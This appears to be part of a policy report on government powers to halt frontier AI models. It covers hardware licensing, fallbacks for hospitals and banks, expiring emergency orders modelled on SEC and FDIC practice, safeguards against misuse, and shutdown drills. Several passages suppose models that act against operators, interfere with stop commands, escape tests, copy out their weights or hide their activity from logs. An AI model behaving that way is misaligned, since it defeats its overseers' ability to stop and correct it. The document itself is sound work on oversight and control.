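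Whether a halt is useful when rivals offer similar models depends on the danger. If officials fear criminal misuse, halting one model does little once criminals can get the same capabilities from another company. But if a model has started acting against its operators, halting it is useful even when a rival's similar model is behaving normally.

Perez therefore argues for a second layer of law to prepare for cases where a stop fails, much as climate policy both cuts emissions and prepares for floods. This would mean having several independent ways to stop a system, and plans to contain and repair harm already under way.

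### Chips that need permission to run

Some researchers want to extend a government's reach by building the halt mechanism into the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" for training runs above a set amount of computation. One part is offline licensing, which typically lets a chip run only while it holds a valid digital licence. An authority must renew the licence, and it orders a halt when it stops renewing it.

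The other parts include caps on computation built into the chips, a worldwide register of chips, checks on buyers and limits on production. Al Ramiah and colleagues think hardware controls, tracking and binding rules would each fail without the others. They concede that experts would have to revise any threshold regularly, because developers keep learning to train capable models with less computation.

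Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of controls inside chips as "low", meaning that they lack even working prototypes, but rate data-centre controls as "high". They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development worldwide, so they had no obvious motive to understate how ready the chip controls are. For the next few years, a government that wants to stop a cluster will probably have to call the people who run it.

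Existing chips are another obstacle. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, if every new chip needed a licence from today, licensed chips would supply about 90% of the total after two years. The other 10% would equal all of today's AI computing power, which was enough to train every current frontier model.

The most serious drawback is that a refusal to renew a licence and a breakdown in the renewal system have the same effect on a chip. Suppose licences expire evenly over time and the authority issues no renewals.

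| Length of licence | Chips stopped after three days | Time until all have stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 100% | 1 day |
| 7 days | 43% | 7 days |
| 30 days | 10% | 30 days |

Only the one-day licence would stop everything within a 72-hour crisis. But chips would stop just as quickly whether the authority deliberately ordered a halt, lost its computers to an attack or sent its staff home in a funding lapse. If one-day licences had depended on an office that closed for the 43-day US funding lapse of autumn 2025, every licensed chip would have been idle for about six weeks, including those that hospitals and banks relied on.

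Gruetzemacher recommends that a circuit breaker leave systems disconnected if it breaks. That is right for one agent or one test, where an unnecessary stop does little harm. But if the rule applied to every AI chip in a country, a failure at the office in charge would cause a national emergency.

A better design would combine a long licence with a signed order to stop. Each chip would renew a 30-day licence every day, so it could keep running for at least 29 days if the authority stopped issuing renewals. In a crisis, the authority could send an order that would stop connected chips within minutes. An operator could evade the order by disconnecting its chips from the network, but their licences would then expire within a month. The design would take longer to stop a defiant operator, but it would prevent a regulator's failure from quickly shutting down chips, and most developers are likely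 to comply with a stop order anyway.

### Who loses service, and what they can use instead

Gruetzemacher points out that officials are more likely to approve a shutdown if they know society can cope with it. Preparing a model's users for a shutdown therefore makes the authority to order one more credible.

More users now need that preparation. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, cites a Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI. Almost a quarter used AI agents at least moderately, but only one in five had a mature system for governing them. If an agent stops, the team may have nobody left who knows how to do its work, whereas a person can usually do a chatbot's task, though more slowly.

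TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) suggests that businesses keep a second system ready to take over immediately. This is good advice, but both systems may fail at once. The Express Tribune's *Major AI platforms suffer outages* describes a Microsoft email outage, apparently the one in November, during which users also reported trouble with Claude, ChatGPT and Grok.

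A halt could also overload competing services. If a model with 40% of the market goes offline and its customers divide equally between two rivals with 30% each, each rival's load rises by two-thirds. Essential users should therefore pay to reserve capacity with a second supplier or keep a smaller open-weight model on their own machines, although published weights make a halt less effective.

Few uses need an exemption from the halt if they have a fallback. An official could ask how soon somebody would be hurt without the model:

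| Harm begins | Examples | What the user needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within minutes | Drug checks, emergency calls, grid control | A fallback that is already running |
| Within hours | Hospital notes, bank fraud checks | A fallback that staff can start the same night |
| Within days | Payroll, customer service | A second supplier or a manual procedure |
| Later | Marketing, most software development | Nothing special |

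An exemption makes sense only for a use in the first two rows that has no working fallback yet. It should be short, cover one narrow task and end as soon as the fallback is running.

### How regulators close a bank over a weekend

Bank regulators have a well-tested way to close a bank while keeping its services running. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits at US banks, normally spends weeks quietly looking for a buyer before a bank closes. The closure usually comes on a Friday evening. FDIC staff go through the accounts over the weekend, and on Monday the branches open under the buyer's name. Customers can still use their cards and receive their wages, even though the owners may have lost everything.

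Silicon Valley Bank failed too fast for regulators to line up a buyer. On 9 March 2023 its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, and regulators closed it the next morning. The FDIC at first promised access by Monday only to insured deposits, up to $250,000 per customer. Many technology companies had far more than that in the bank and didn't know whether they could pay their staff. On Sunday the government promised to protect every deposit, and on Monday the FDIC opened a temporary "bridge bank" with the old bank's accounts. Payments continued only because officials made that large commitment within two days of the closure.

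A developer and its regulator could prepare the same kind of transfer for AI. They would list the customers who can't wait out a halt, choose an earlier or rival model to act as the bridge bank for each, reserve the capacity and agree who would run it. A halt could then stop the dangerous model while most essential work continued.

AI services are harder to transfer than bank deposits in one respect, which is that two models can give different answers to the same question. Each essential customer therefore has to test the replacement on its own work beforehand. Officials also can't count on a quiet weekend for the transfer, because hospitals are open on Saturday and a model that is copying out its weights could finish before Friday evening.

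### A hospital loses its model on a Friday night

Suppose a hospital uses one model for four jobs, and a 48-hour halt begins at 10 p.m. on a Friday.

| Job | What happens without it | Fallback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking drug orders for dangerous doses | A patient could be harmed within the hour | Older rule-based software |
| Ranking scans by urgency | An urgent scan may wait behind routine ones | The referring doctor marks urgent scans |
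| Drafting emergency doctors' notes | Doctors fall behind | Doctors write their own |
| Booking clinic appointments | Very little before Monday | Wait |

The drug check is the most urgent. If the hospital issues 150 drug orders an hour and needs two hours to start the older software, 300 orders go through unchecked. If one order in 1,000 contains a dangerous error that the software would catch, the chance that at least one gets through is roughly one in four. Keeping the older software running alongside the model all year removes the two-hour gap and probably costs little.

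Writing the notes without the model requires more staff. Suppose the emergency department sees ten patients an hour, and each note takes a doctor two minutes with the model and eight without it. The extra six minutes per patient add up to an hour of work every hour, so the department needs one more doctor on duty throughout the weekend, or six eight-hour shifts. The hospital could find some of this time by postponing planned operations, as several did in July 2024 when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world.

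The hospital can't plan any of this unless it knows that the outage is a halt rather than a brief fault. A notice giving the expected length of the halt would let the night manager decide at 10 p.m. whether to call in extra doctors, instead of waiting until morning to see whether the model came back.

If the hospital had no older software, officials might let the hospital keep the drug check for 12 hours, through a connection that accepted only drug orders. That would be reasonable if they feared that outsiders would misuse the model. If they feared that the model itself had become unreliable or was working against its users, it shouldn't check doses, and the hospital would need to call in a second pharmacist.

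## Reviewing, renewing and ending a halt, and preventing misuse

A night manager who calls in extra doctors for a 48-hour halt needs to know whether it will end after 48 hours. That depends on whether the halt lapses unless someone renews it, or continues until someone lifts it.

If a halt expires unless officials renew it, they have to keep justifying it, which guards against abuse. But a leadership dispute or a network failure could prevent renewal, and a dangerous model could return to service during the crisis. If a halt instead continues until officials lift it, either problem could keep a harmless model off for months.

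Frequent renewals make an accidental lapse more likely. Suppose a justified halt has to last 14 days, and at each renewal there is a 10% chance that nobody can renew it.

| Design | Renewals | Chance that the halt lasts 14 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renew every 48 hours | 6 | 53% |
| 48 hours, then 72 hours, then nine days | 2 | 81% |
| The same, with a stand-in who fails independently | 2 | 98% |

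The model should also not restart automatically when an order ends. The company should then be free to restart it, but engineers should turn it back on only after someone at the company has signed a decision to do so.

### How the US securities regulator limits its emergency orders

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has long issued emergency orders that expire. The US Code gives it three powers with different time limits.

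| Order | Time limit | The president's role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspend trading in one security | 10 business days | None |
| Change or impose market rules in an emergency | 10 business days, or up to 30 calendar days in total if the SEC finds that the emergency still exists | Can end the order |
| Suspend all trading | 90 calendar days | Must first tell the SEC that he does not disapprove |

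The SEC can suspend trading in a stock for up to ten days at a time, but from April 1975 to May 1976 it kept Canadian Javelin's shares suspended by issuing 37 orders in a row. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the SEC could not keep renewing a suspension on the same facts, even if it reconsidered the need each time. A law on AI halts should include the same rule. Otherwise, an official could extend a 48-hour halt indefinitely by signing a new order every two days.

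A short order usually ends before a judge can rule on it. The Court decided the case even though no suspension was still in force, because the SEC might well do the same thing again. Congress could likewise let a company get a ruling on a halt that has already ended, so that officials would know whether they could lawfully repeat it.

In practice, the SEC often extends an emergency order at its first expiry date, and the order ends when it reaches the final limit. The SEC (2001) extended its order after the attacks of 11 September 2001 by five business days. The SEC (2008) also extended the first emergency order of the financial crisis, which was due to end on 29 July. A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives (2001) would have allowed such orders to last 30 business days, and sometimes 90 calendar days, but in 2004 Congress set the present limit of 30 calendar days.

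### The 2008 ban on short selling

The SEC used the power most famously on the evening of 18 September 2008, three days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. It banned short selling in 797 financial stocks from the next morning. Short sellers sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, and the SEC feared that this was driving down the share prices of sound banks.

*Shackling Short Sellers* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2013) reports that within three days the SEC had amended its order banning short selling and handed control of the list of covered companies to the stock exchanges. The exchanges added companies the SEC had overlooked, along with General Motors and General Electric, which had large finance businesses, and the list grew to nearly 1,000. An AI halt order written overnight will probably contain mistakes too. Officials should be able to narrow it at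 any time, but should need a new finding to widen it.

When the first ten business days ran out on 2 October, the SEC (2008) extended its short-selling ban until three business days after the president signed the bank rescue law or until 17 October, whichever came first. The president signed it on 3 October, and the ban ended on 8 October. This is a good model for the expiry date of an AI halt, which could end 24 hours after the developer's repair passes an agreed test or on day 14, whichever is earlier.

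The reasons for the extension were much weaker. The SEC wrote that it had "carefully reevaluated" the markets, but its order contains no figures on the ban's effects in its first two weeks. Boehmer and colleagues later compared the banned stocks with similar ones that were not banned. Short selling in the largest banned stocks fell by about 77%. In all but the smallest banned stocks, trading became markedly more expensive and prices more erratic, and they found no sign that the ban had raised prices. *Regulatory Politics and Short Selling* (2010), by Erik Sirri, who ran the SEC's trading division during the ban, finds that the orders offered no evidence that abusive short selling was distorting prices. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, said at the end of 2008 that "the Commission would not do it again", according to the CFA Institute's *Research Shows Short-Selling Bans Can Cause More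 Harm Than Good* (2011).

The hard limit kept a mistaken policy to 20 days instead of years. But the requirement to find that the emergency still existed seems to have had little effect. Anyone renewing an AI halt should have to report what it has achieved, how it has harmed users and what investigators have learned since the last decision.

An expiry date can't stop officials from continuing the same policy under another law. In a speech published by the SEC, a commissioner noted that a separate emergency rule from September 2008, on the late delivery of shares, stayed in place as an "interim final temporary rule". That may have been good policy, but a developer would want assurance that officials could not reimpose an expired halt the next day as an export control.

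### Emergencies that last for decades

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets a president renew an emergency indefinitely. According to the Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers*, Congress included three safeguards in the Act: an emergency would end after a year unless the president renewed it, Congress could end it without the president's signature, and Congress would meet every six months to consider doing so.

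The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't use that kind of veto. To end an emergency, Congress now has to pass a law, which the president can refuse to sign. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both attempts.

Renewing a national emergency takes the president very little effort. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) extends for another year an emergency that President Carter declared on 14 November 1979, during the hostage crisis. The notice gives its reasons in two sentences, including that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized". Successive presidents have wanted to keep measures that legally depend on the emergency, and the president who benefits from the power also decides whether to renew it.

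Giving a different body the power to renew a halt helps only if that body is willing to refuse. Israel has been under a declared state of emergency since 1948. Its parliament can renew the declaration each year, but Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* finds that renewal has become routine.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, would reverse the American default by ending an emergency after about 20 days unless Congress approved it, and by requiring new approval each year after that. This limit is sensible for a long halt, but Fable 5 was back within 20 days, so in a crisis lasting days the check has to come from someone who can meet faster than Congress.

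### Bruce Ackerman's rising majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the September 11 attacks, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed making each renewal of emergency powers harder than the last. The president could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of Congress could then continue the emergency for about two months. Continuing it further would take 60% for the next two months, 70% for the two after that, and 80% from then on. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which the first extension needs a majority of the National Assembly and later ones need 60%. Ackerman would also give opposition parties special access to information about how the government was using its powers, since members can't judge a renewal if they only hear the government's side.

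Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, object that even this emergency could last hundreds of days. They expect that having an emergency procedure will create pressure to use it, because a politician who says an attack was not serious enough will look weak. After several false alarms, the public may stop taking declarations seriously. They also argue that much useful security work is dull and continuous, so the powers Ackerman proposes would be too broad and end too soon.

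The last objection applies to AI as well. A government that relied on halts and neglected routine monitoring would have little idea when to order one. The objection about length is easier to meet, because a law can set the length of a halt in days.

Requiring a larger majority for each renewal has another weakness in an institutional crisis, because absent members count against renewal. On the five-member panel from the earlier example, needing four votes instead of three would cut the chance of renewal from 94% to 74%, even if every member supported the halt. Some justified halts would therefore end only because two members were out of contact. It seems better to keep the number of votes constant and raise the standard of evidence with each renewal.

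### Combining the two defaults

For a model that customers use, a workable sequence might be:

| Period | Who approves it | Longest length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First order | The authorised official or panel | 48 hours |
| One extension | A deputy who did not sign the first order | 72 hours, to day 5 |
| First review | Two of three members of an independent board | 9 days, to day 14 |
| Final review | The same board, after hearing the developer again | 16 days, to day 30 |

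The deputy works for the same department, so this is a weak check, but a second person does read the evidence. The board should be a stronger check, and could consist of a retired judge, a technical expert from outside government and an official from another department, each with a named stand-in. After day 30, the government would have to seek a permanent restriction through a full hearing.

If the board meets and votes against renewal, the order should end at once. If too few members can be reached, the halt could continue for one further 72-hour period. The developer should also be able to convene the board. Otherwise, an official could prolong a halt by never arranging the meeting.

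If the government were still unable to act after those 72 hours, the halt on customers' use would end even if the danger was real. One way to limit the harm is to set no time limit on a pause in training and internal use, as with a duty officer's pause. The company would need a right to go to court if that pause dragged on.

### The AI Kill Switch Act in a four-day crisis

H.R. 9917, the kill switch bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, keeps a halt in force by default. If the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered one at 6 p.m. on a Friday and the danger had passed by 6 p.m. on Tuesday, the halt would continue unless someone ended it.

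| Step under the bill | Latest time | Hours after the order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company petitions the Secretary | Sunday, 6 p.m. | 48 |
| **The danger has passed** | **Tuesday, 6 p.m.** | **96** |
| The Secretary answers a petition filed at once | Wednesday, 6 p.m. | 120 |
| The Secretary answers a petition filed at the deadline | The next Friday, 6 p.m. | 168 |
| The company asks a court to review the order | About eight and a half weeks later | 1,440 |

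A company that petitioned immediately might still get no answer until a day after the crisis ended. The halt stays in force while the Secretary considers the petition, so the delay does no harm if the order was right. But a company that was wrongly ordered to halt loses all four days without anyone having to respond to its arguments.

A company in the middle of a leadership dispute could also miss the 48-hour deadline because nobody had clear authority to sign the petition. It could still go to the appeals court right away, since the 60 days are only an outer limit, but the bill sets no deadline for the judges.

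In the worst case, the Secretary is absent, so the petition would fail unread and nobody would be required to lift the halt on Tuesday.

The independent board could give the company the prompt hearing it needs. It should take over any petition that the Secretary hasn't answered within 24 hours and give a provisional answer by the third day.

The securities law is a useful model for the court stage. A court can't suspend an SEC emergency order until a panel of judges has held a hearing and found the order unlawful. The judges consider only the information the SEC had when it acted. This protects an urgent order from a hasty ruling by one judge. Copying these rules for AI halts would be fair only if the panel also had to hear the case quickly, say within five days.

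### What has to happen before a model restarts

The order, or a written supplement issued within 24 hours, should state the conditions for restarting. Officials should be able to add a condition later only if they learn something new. The conditions also have to be achievable, unlike the unbreakable safeguards that officials reportedly demanded in June.

The official who ordered the halt shouldn't certify the restart, because lifting the halt early may look like admitting a mistake. The developer shouldn't certify it alone either, since it loses money every day the halt lasts. A testing laboratory should report whether the model meets the conditions, and the board should decide whether to restart it. The government needs a second laboratory under contract in case a funding lapse closes the first.

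The tests depend on why officials halted the model:

| Reason for the halt | What the laboratory should check |
| --- | --- |
| A jailbreak | The reported method and close variants no longer work |
| An agent escaped from a test | Engineers have closed the route, and the model can't get out when given the same task again |
| The model interfered with a stop command | The command works on every copy, from equipment the model can't reach |
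| Monitoring failed | The logs are complete again, and someone has explained the gap |

If 300 varied attempts at a jailbreak all fail, that suggests the method now works less than about 1% of the time. The test reveals little about untried methods, so the model should return in stages, as Mythos 5 did when it returned to a vetted list of organisations in June. It could run first in isolation, then for vetted customers, then for a small share of the public and finally for everyone. Each stage should end automatically if the problem comes back.

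The stages are better measured in tasks than in days. If a model normally performs a million tasks a day and returns to 5% of its users, it performs 50,000 a day. Three days, or 150,000 tasks, without a dangerous failure would show with 95% confidence that such failures happen less than about once in 50,000 tasks. At full use, that could still mean about 20 failures a day. If even one would be a disaster, a few days without a failure at 5% are not enough, and the developer has to show that it has removed the cause.

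A halted training run should resume from a checkpoint that engineers saved before the problem began. If they can't tell when it began, they should use an earlier checkpoint and accept losing more of the training.

A halt also gives the government bargaining power, since a company losing $10 million a day will agree to many demands. Before the June controls ended, Anthropic made promises that covered future models as well as the two that officials had halted. Those promises may be worthwhile, but another official could ask a company to lower its price on a government contract or drop a lawsuit.

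The law should therefore limit the conditions for ending a halt to the danger named in the order, and the government should publish them with any security details removed. If the laboratory reports that the model has passed and the board doesn't object within 24 hours, the halt should end. Officials could negotiate about other matters afterwards, when the company is free to refuse. They would lose some useful concessions, but companies would have less reason to treat every safety order as the start of a negotiation.

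### How people could misuse a halt

The most obvious misuse, and a realistic one, is to punish a company that officials dislike. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* reports that a federal judge found the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. After a dispute like that, even a halt ordered in good faith will look like revenge to many people.

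Officials may also want to use an emergency power to pursue a different policy. In July 2026 Senator Rick Scott and Representative John Moolenaar asked the SEC to suspend trading for ten business days in any covered Chinese company that the government adds to a national-security list. Securities Lawyer 101's *Could the SEC Suspend Alibaba, Baidu, NIO and Other Chinese Military-Linked Stocks?* (2026) warns that such a suspension can be "a practical death sentence for a stock". An AI company could suffer similar lasting damage even if a halt expires after two days, because customers who move to a rival in that time may not come back.

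That also makes a halt valuable to competitors. A rival could exaggerate a flaw to officials, or an official who owned shares in the rival could give a weak report too much weight. A government could suppress speech by using a security flaw as a pretext to halt a popular model the week before an election, when many voters were using it to read about the candidates.

A criminal or a foreign state with a stolen signing key could, without persuading anyone, switch off a model that hospitals and banks rely on.

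The most serious misuse would come in a struggle over who governs, when emergency powers are tempting. The New Republic's *Congress Needs to Rein in Presidential Emergency Powers Now* reports that President Trump explored using them to interfere with the certification of the election he had lost. A faction with a halt power could switch off the models its opponents used and keep its own running. It could also lift a justified halt to use a dangerous model, so the power to end a halt needs protection too.

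No single safeguard covers all of this, and some cost more time than others.

| Safeguard | Misuse it makes harder | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A second signature, from another department | A personal grudge, a stolen key | Up to an hour |
| Copies of every order go at once to a court and to leaders of both parties in Congress | Secret orders, power struggles | None |
| Officials declare their financial interests in advance | Helping a rival | None |
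| A laboratory runs the same test on rival models | Singling out one company | None if it happens during the halt |
| The order can't demand copies of the weights or their deletion | Theft, seizure of the model | None |
| Any exemption for the government's own use needs the board's approval | A faction keeping its own model running | None for the halt |
| A judge confirms any halt of a public model in the month before a national election | Silencing speech | None if within 24 hours afterwards |
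| A court approves every halt in advance | Nearly all of these | Hours to days |

Requiring a second signature is worth the hour it takes. If each of two separate keys has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that both are stolen that year is one in 10,000. The option in the last row offers the most protection, but it could use up most of the time available in a fast crisis. For a short halt, a judge who reviews the order afterwards provides much of the same protection, while for a long halt there is time to ask for the judge's approval first.

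Ackerman would compensate innocent people whom the government detained in an emergency, and a halt law could do the same for companies. At $10 million a day, compensation for a mistaken 48-hour halt would be $20 million. Paying for every mistake would make officials too cautious, because most short halts that are justified when ordered turn out to be unnecessary. It would be better to pay only when a court finds that the official had no reasonable grounds or acted in bad faith.

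### The case against having the power at all

Some people think no set of safeguards would be enough. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* reports that about 90% of the world's constitutions have emergency provisions, and that governments use them often and in ways that are far from innocuous. Ackerman concedes that officials may look for reasons to use any emergency power they have. Tribe and Gudridge recall Justice Robert Jackson's warning in 1944, when the Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Jackson feared that the principle the Court had approved would lie about "like a loaded weapon" for any later official who could claim an urgent need.

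There is also a practical objection that a halt can't reach downloaded or stolen copies, so the power is stronger against law-abiding companies than against criminals. Developers can already stop their own models and understand them better than officials do. Ranjith Raghunath of the firm CX Data Labs told TechRound that companies are the best place to regulate AI, in part because the current government uses regulation "as a cudgel".

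These arguments are weaker because the government can impose something close to a halt without a halt law. In June, officials used an export rule to get much the same result. Leaving the matter to developers also fails when a company's leaders are fighting each other or would lose too much by stopping.

A new law could still make things worse if it only added to the powers officials already have. Congress could prevent this by making the new law the only way to halt a model inside the United States for safety reasons, and by barring officials from using export letters or emergency declarations for that purpose. Otherwise, an official who disliked the law's deadlines and second-signature requirement could avoid them by using the older laws.

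## Testing the arrangement with drills

A halt law can name deputies, set deadlines and require signed orders, and still fail in a crisis because a phone number is out of date. Rehearsals are the easiest way to find such faults. Governments and companies have begun to hold exercises about AI crises, but nearly all the known ones are discussions. No public account describes an exercise in which officials ordered a developer to switch off a real model.

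### What AI exercises have found

RAND has probably run the most exercises, with hundreds of "Day After" simulations according to a page on its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that could match people at almost any intellectual task.) The robot-insurgency exercise is one of the closest to a decision to halt an AI. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours, and the players did not prepare.

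Smith and colleagues list 50 participants. Only 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. The results are therefore better evidence of what informed people would want in a crisis than of how a real cabinet would behave.

The players favoured aggressive and disruptive measures because they were uncertain about further attacks. They wanted to disconnect vulnerable infrastructure before attackers reached it but didn't know which systems were most at risk, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also asked how much economic damage their emergency measures would do. A halt authority could prepare both answers in advance by listing every company that hosts each model and every service that depends on it.

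RAND's game began with all the decision-makers in the room. Players didn't have to reach a Secretary who was on a plane, for example, so the game couldn't test whether the right people would have met at all.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 in each country. They played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used a fictional model, FlowGPT, to carry out a wave of cyberattacks. Nobody had agreed beforehand when such attacks would count as a national crisis, so the players spent time arguing about what they were facing. They had no independent way to assess the model and relied on what its developer chose to tell them.

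The government in this scenario had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. This conflict is a good reason to draw a halt panel from several departments and exclude anyone responsible for the investment. In the second round, an equally capable open-weight rival with few safeguards appeared, and the ministers' leverage over FlowGPT's developer no longer helped them.

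RAND's biological exercise had more players, with 119 participants across ten runs. In its scenario, an AI-designed virus escaped by accident and caused a pandemic (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*). The players' advice depended partly on whether they thought it better to restrict AI models or to pursue particular groups. Their highest priority was early warning of outbreaks, which seems right, since halting a model does not stop a virus that is already spreading.

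The first US federal exercise on an AI security incident took place in June 2024, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). More than 50 experts from governments and companies spent four hours on a simulated incident that CISA kept secret. CISA held a second exercise that September and published a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents in January 2025. The playbook is voluntary and doesn't establish who could order a model to be shut down.

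AI companies hold exercises too. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers are privately planning for the public and political backlash that might follow a catastrophe. The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises, while Anthropic declined to comment. The companies may also rehearse shutdowns, but nobody has published results.

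Japan's finance minister said in October that the G7 countries intend to hold tabletop drills on AI risks, though officials had set no date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). The ministers' communiqué, as reported in Radiocor's *G7*, was vaguer, saying that they discussed how frontier models affect cyber risks in finance and how to prepare better together.

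### What repeated drills have changed elsewhere

US agencies have practised continuity plans for decades. President Bush's 2007 policy required annual tests and training, and FEMA has since run government-wide exercises called Eagle Horizon, in which agencies carry out essential duties from alternate sites. Agencies publish little about the results, so it is hard to tell how much the repeated practice has helped.

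Crimson Contagion, a federal health exercise in 2019, simulated a flu pandemic. A draft report that October described confusion over which agency was in charge, but the government didn't fix the problem before COVID-19 arrived months later. In March 2020, partway through the response, the White House moved the lead from the health department to FEMA.

Finance has clearer evidence of improvement. When Hurricane Sandy approached in October 2012, the New York Stock Exchange had a plan to close its trading floor and trade electronically. But few member firms had tested the plan and many were uneasy about using it, so US stock markets closed for two days. Under rules the SEC adopted in 2014, exchanges must make their most important members take part in backup tests at least once a year. The trade body SIFMA coordinates an industry-wide test, and Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Conducts Successful Industry-Wide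 Business Continuity Test* (2026) reports the latest. AI developers have a similar weakness, because they can't prove that a halt works if their cloud partners don't join the test.

Discussion exercises have also led to changes in finance. From 2014, the US Treasury and the banks worked through simulated cyberattacks in the Hamilton exercises. Afterwards the industry created Sheltered Harbor, a scheme in which banks store protected copies of customers' account data so that people can still reach their money if an attack disables their bank.

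In both finance cases, somebody made a specific change after the weakness came to light. Wasil and colleagues recommended holding regular AI emergency drills and updating the plans after each one, and CNAS wants a formal way to review incidents and learn from them. For a halt authority, each drill failure should have a named person who must fix it, and the agency should repeat that part of the drill within a month, because otherwise the same fault will probably recur in the next drill.

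### Discussions, call-outs and live tests

Three kinds of test answer different questions, and a halt authority needs all of them.

| Test | What people do | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discussion exercise | Talk through a scenario for a few hours | Gaps in the law and disputes over who decides | Whether anyone answers the phone or any machine stops |
| Call-out test | Answer an unannounced call and give a code | Who responds, how fast and at what hours | Whether they would decide well |
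| Live test | Stop a real model or training run on a signed order | How long a stop takes, and which hosts or copies staff missed | Whether a company that disagreed would obey, or a model that resisted would stop |

#### Calling at 3 a.m. on a Sunday

A call-out test takes very little effort. If each of the five panel members is called once a month for a year and they answer 48 of the 60 calls within 30 minutes, the measured response rate is 80%, but with so few calls the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 88%. Even at 68%, if any two members are enough to act, the panel would reach its quorum about 96% of the time, assuming the members' absences were independent.

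That average can hide the worst hours. Midnight to 6 a.m. is a quarter of the week, so only about three of 12 rounds of calls at random times would fall in that period. It would be better to hold half the rounds at night or on holiday weekends. Besides answering, an official woken at 3 a.m. should give her code, open a sample file of evidence on a secure device and record a decision. Each round should also include the duty officer at each developer and cloud host.

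#### Stopping something real

For a first live test, a developer could pause a minor training run, or withdraw an old model from one region for an hour on a quiet night. Later tests should cover a full-size run. If chips rent for $3 an hour, leaving 100,000 of them idle for two hours costs $600,000, which a frontier developer can afford once a year. Hospitals and other essential users should switch to their fallbacks during the same test, because withdrawing a model that nobody depends on would not show how users cope without it.

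Inspectors can also test the search for copies, the step that took OpenAI longest in July. They could hide ten harmless, marked files among the developer's stored checkpoints and ask staff to find every copy of a model. If the staff find eight, they have probably missed about a fifth of the real copies too.

People can mistake a drill for a real emergency. On 13 January 2018 a Hawaii emergency worker did this and sent the whole state a warning of an incoming missile. The drill's recorded message had included the words "this is not a drill". Officials took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones, partly because they had no cancellation message ready. Test orders to shut down or pause AI systems should therefore use a separate signing key that works only on the systems in the test, and the cancellation should be ready before the drill begins.

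### A scoring sheet

Drill results are easier to compare from year to year if organisers record the same few numbers. The pass marks below are suggestions. The last column applies the sheet to the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

| Measure | Suggested pass mark | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time for each step | Within that step's limit | 4 hours 38 minutes to carry out the order |
| Share of officials reached within 30 minutes | 80%, and at least two panel members in every round | Not public |
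| Share of hosts confirming that they have stopped | 100% within five hours | Not public |
| Essential services lost | None without a working fallback | Not public |
| Time to restart once officials allow it | One day | About one day |
| Forged orders refused | All | Not tested |

The organisers should report these measures separately rather than as one total, because an authority that passes every other measure but can't reach one host has still left the model running. They should also report the slowest result for each step next to the typical one, because a real emergency may well happen under poor conditions.

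### A hypothetical 96-hour crisis

The following scenario is invented. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, a developer's monitoring software reports that agents running on its public model sent data to an unknown server during a 40-minute gap in their activity logs. The cause could be a logging fault, a criminal using stolen accounts, or the model hiding its own activity.

Half of the developer's board dismissed the chief executive on Thursday, and two people now claim the job. Three cloud companies host the model, one of them small. The Secretary of Homeland Security is on a flight until Saturday morning.

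In fact a criminal has told the agents to collect passwords and hide what they are doing. The agents can move to any host that still offers the model. By 6 a.m. on Monday, hour 60, they will have enough passwords to break into a national payments network.

One column of the timeline applies H.R. 9917 as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, assuming that its rules are in force and that its revenue test covers this model. The other applies a composite of the rules suggested so far:

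- The developer must phone the government within hours.
- Any two of five panel members can order a 48-hour halt, if two independent records support it.
- The signed order goes to the developer and every host at once.
- The developer's duty officer carries it out without asking the board.
- A deputy can extend the halt once, and an independent board decides after that.

In both versions, the developer's on-call engineer phones the government at 8 p.m. on Friday. This assumption favors the bill, which would allow the developer 15 days to report.

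| Time (hours since the alert) | H.R. 9917 as introduced | Composite design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friday 8 p.m. (2) | The engineer phones CISA by choice | The engineer phones as the law requires, and the duty officer pauses internal agents |
| Friday 10 p.m. (4) | **Stall:** CISA can't reach the Secretary | Three of five panel members answer, but they have only one record |
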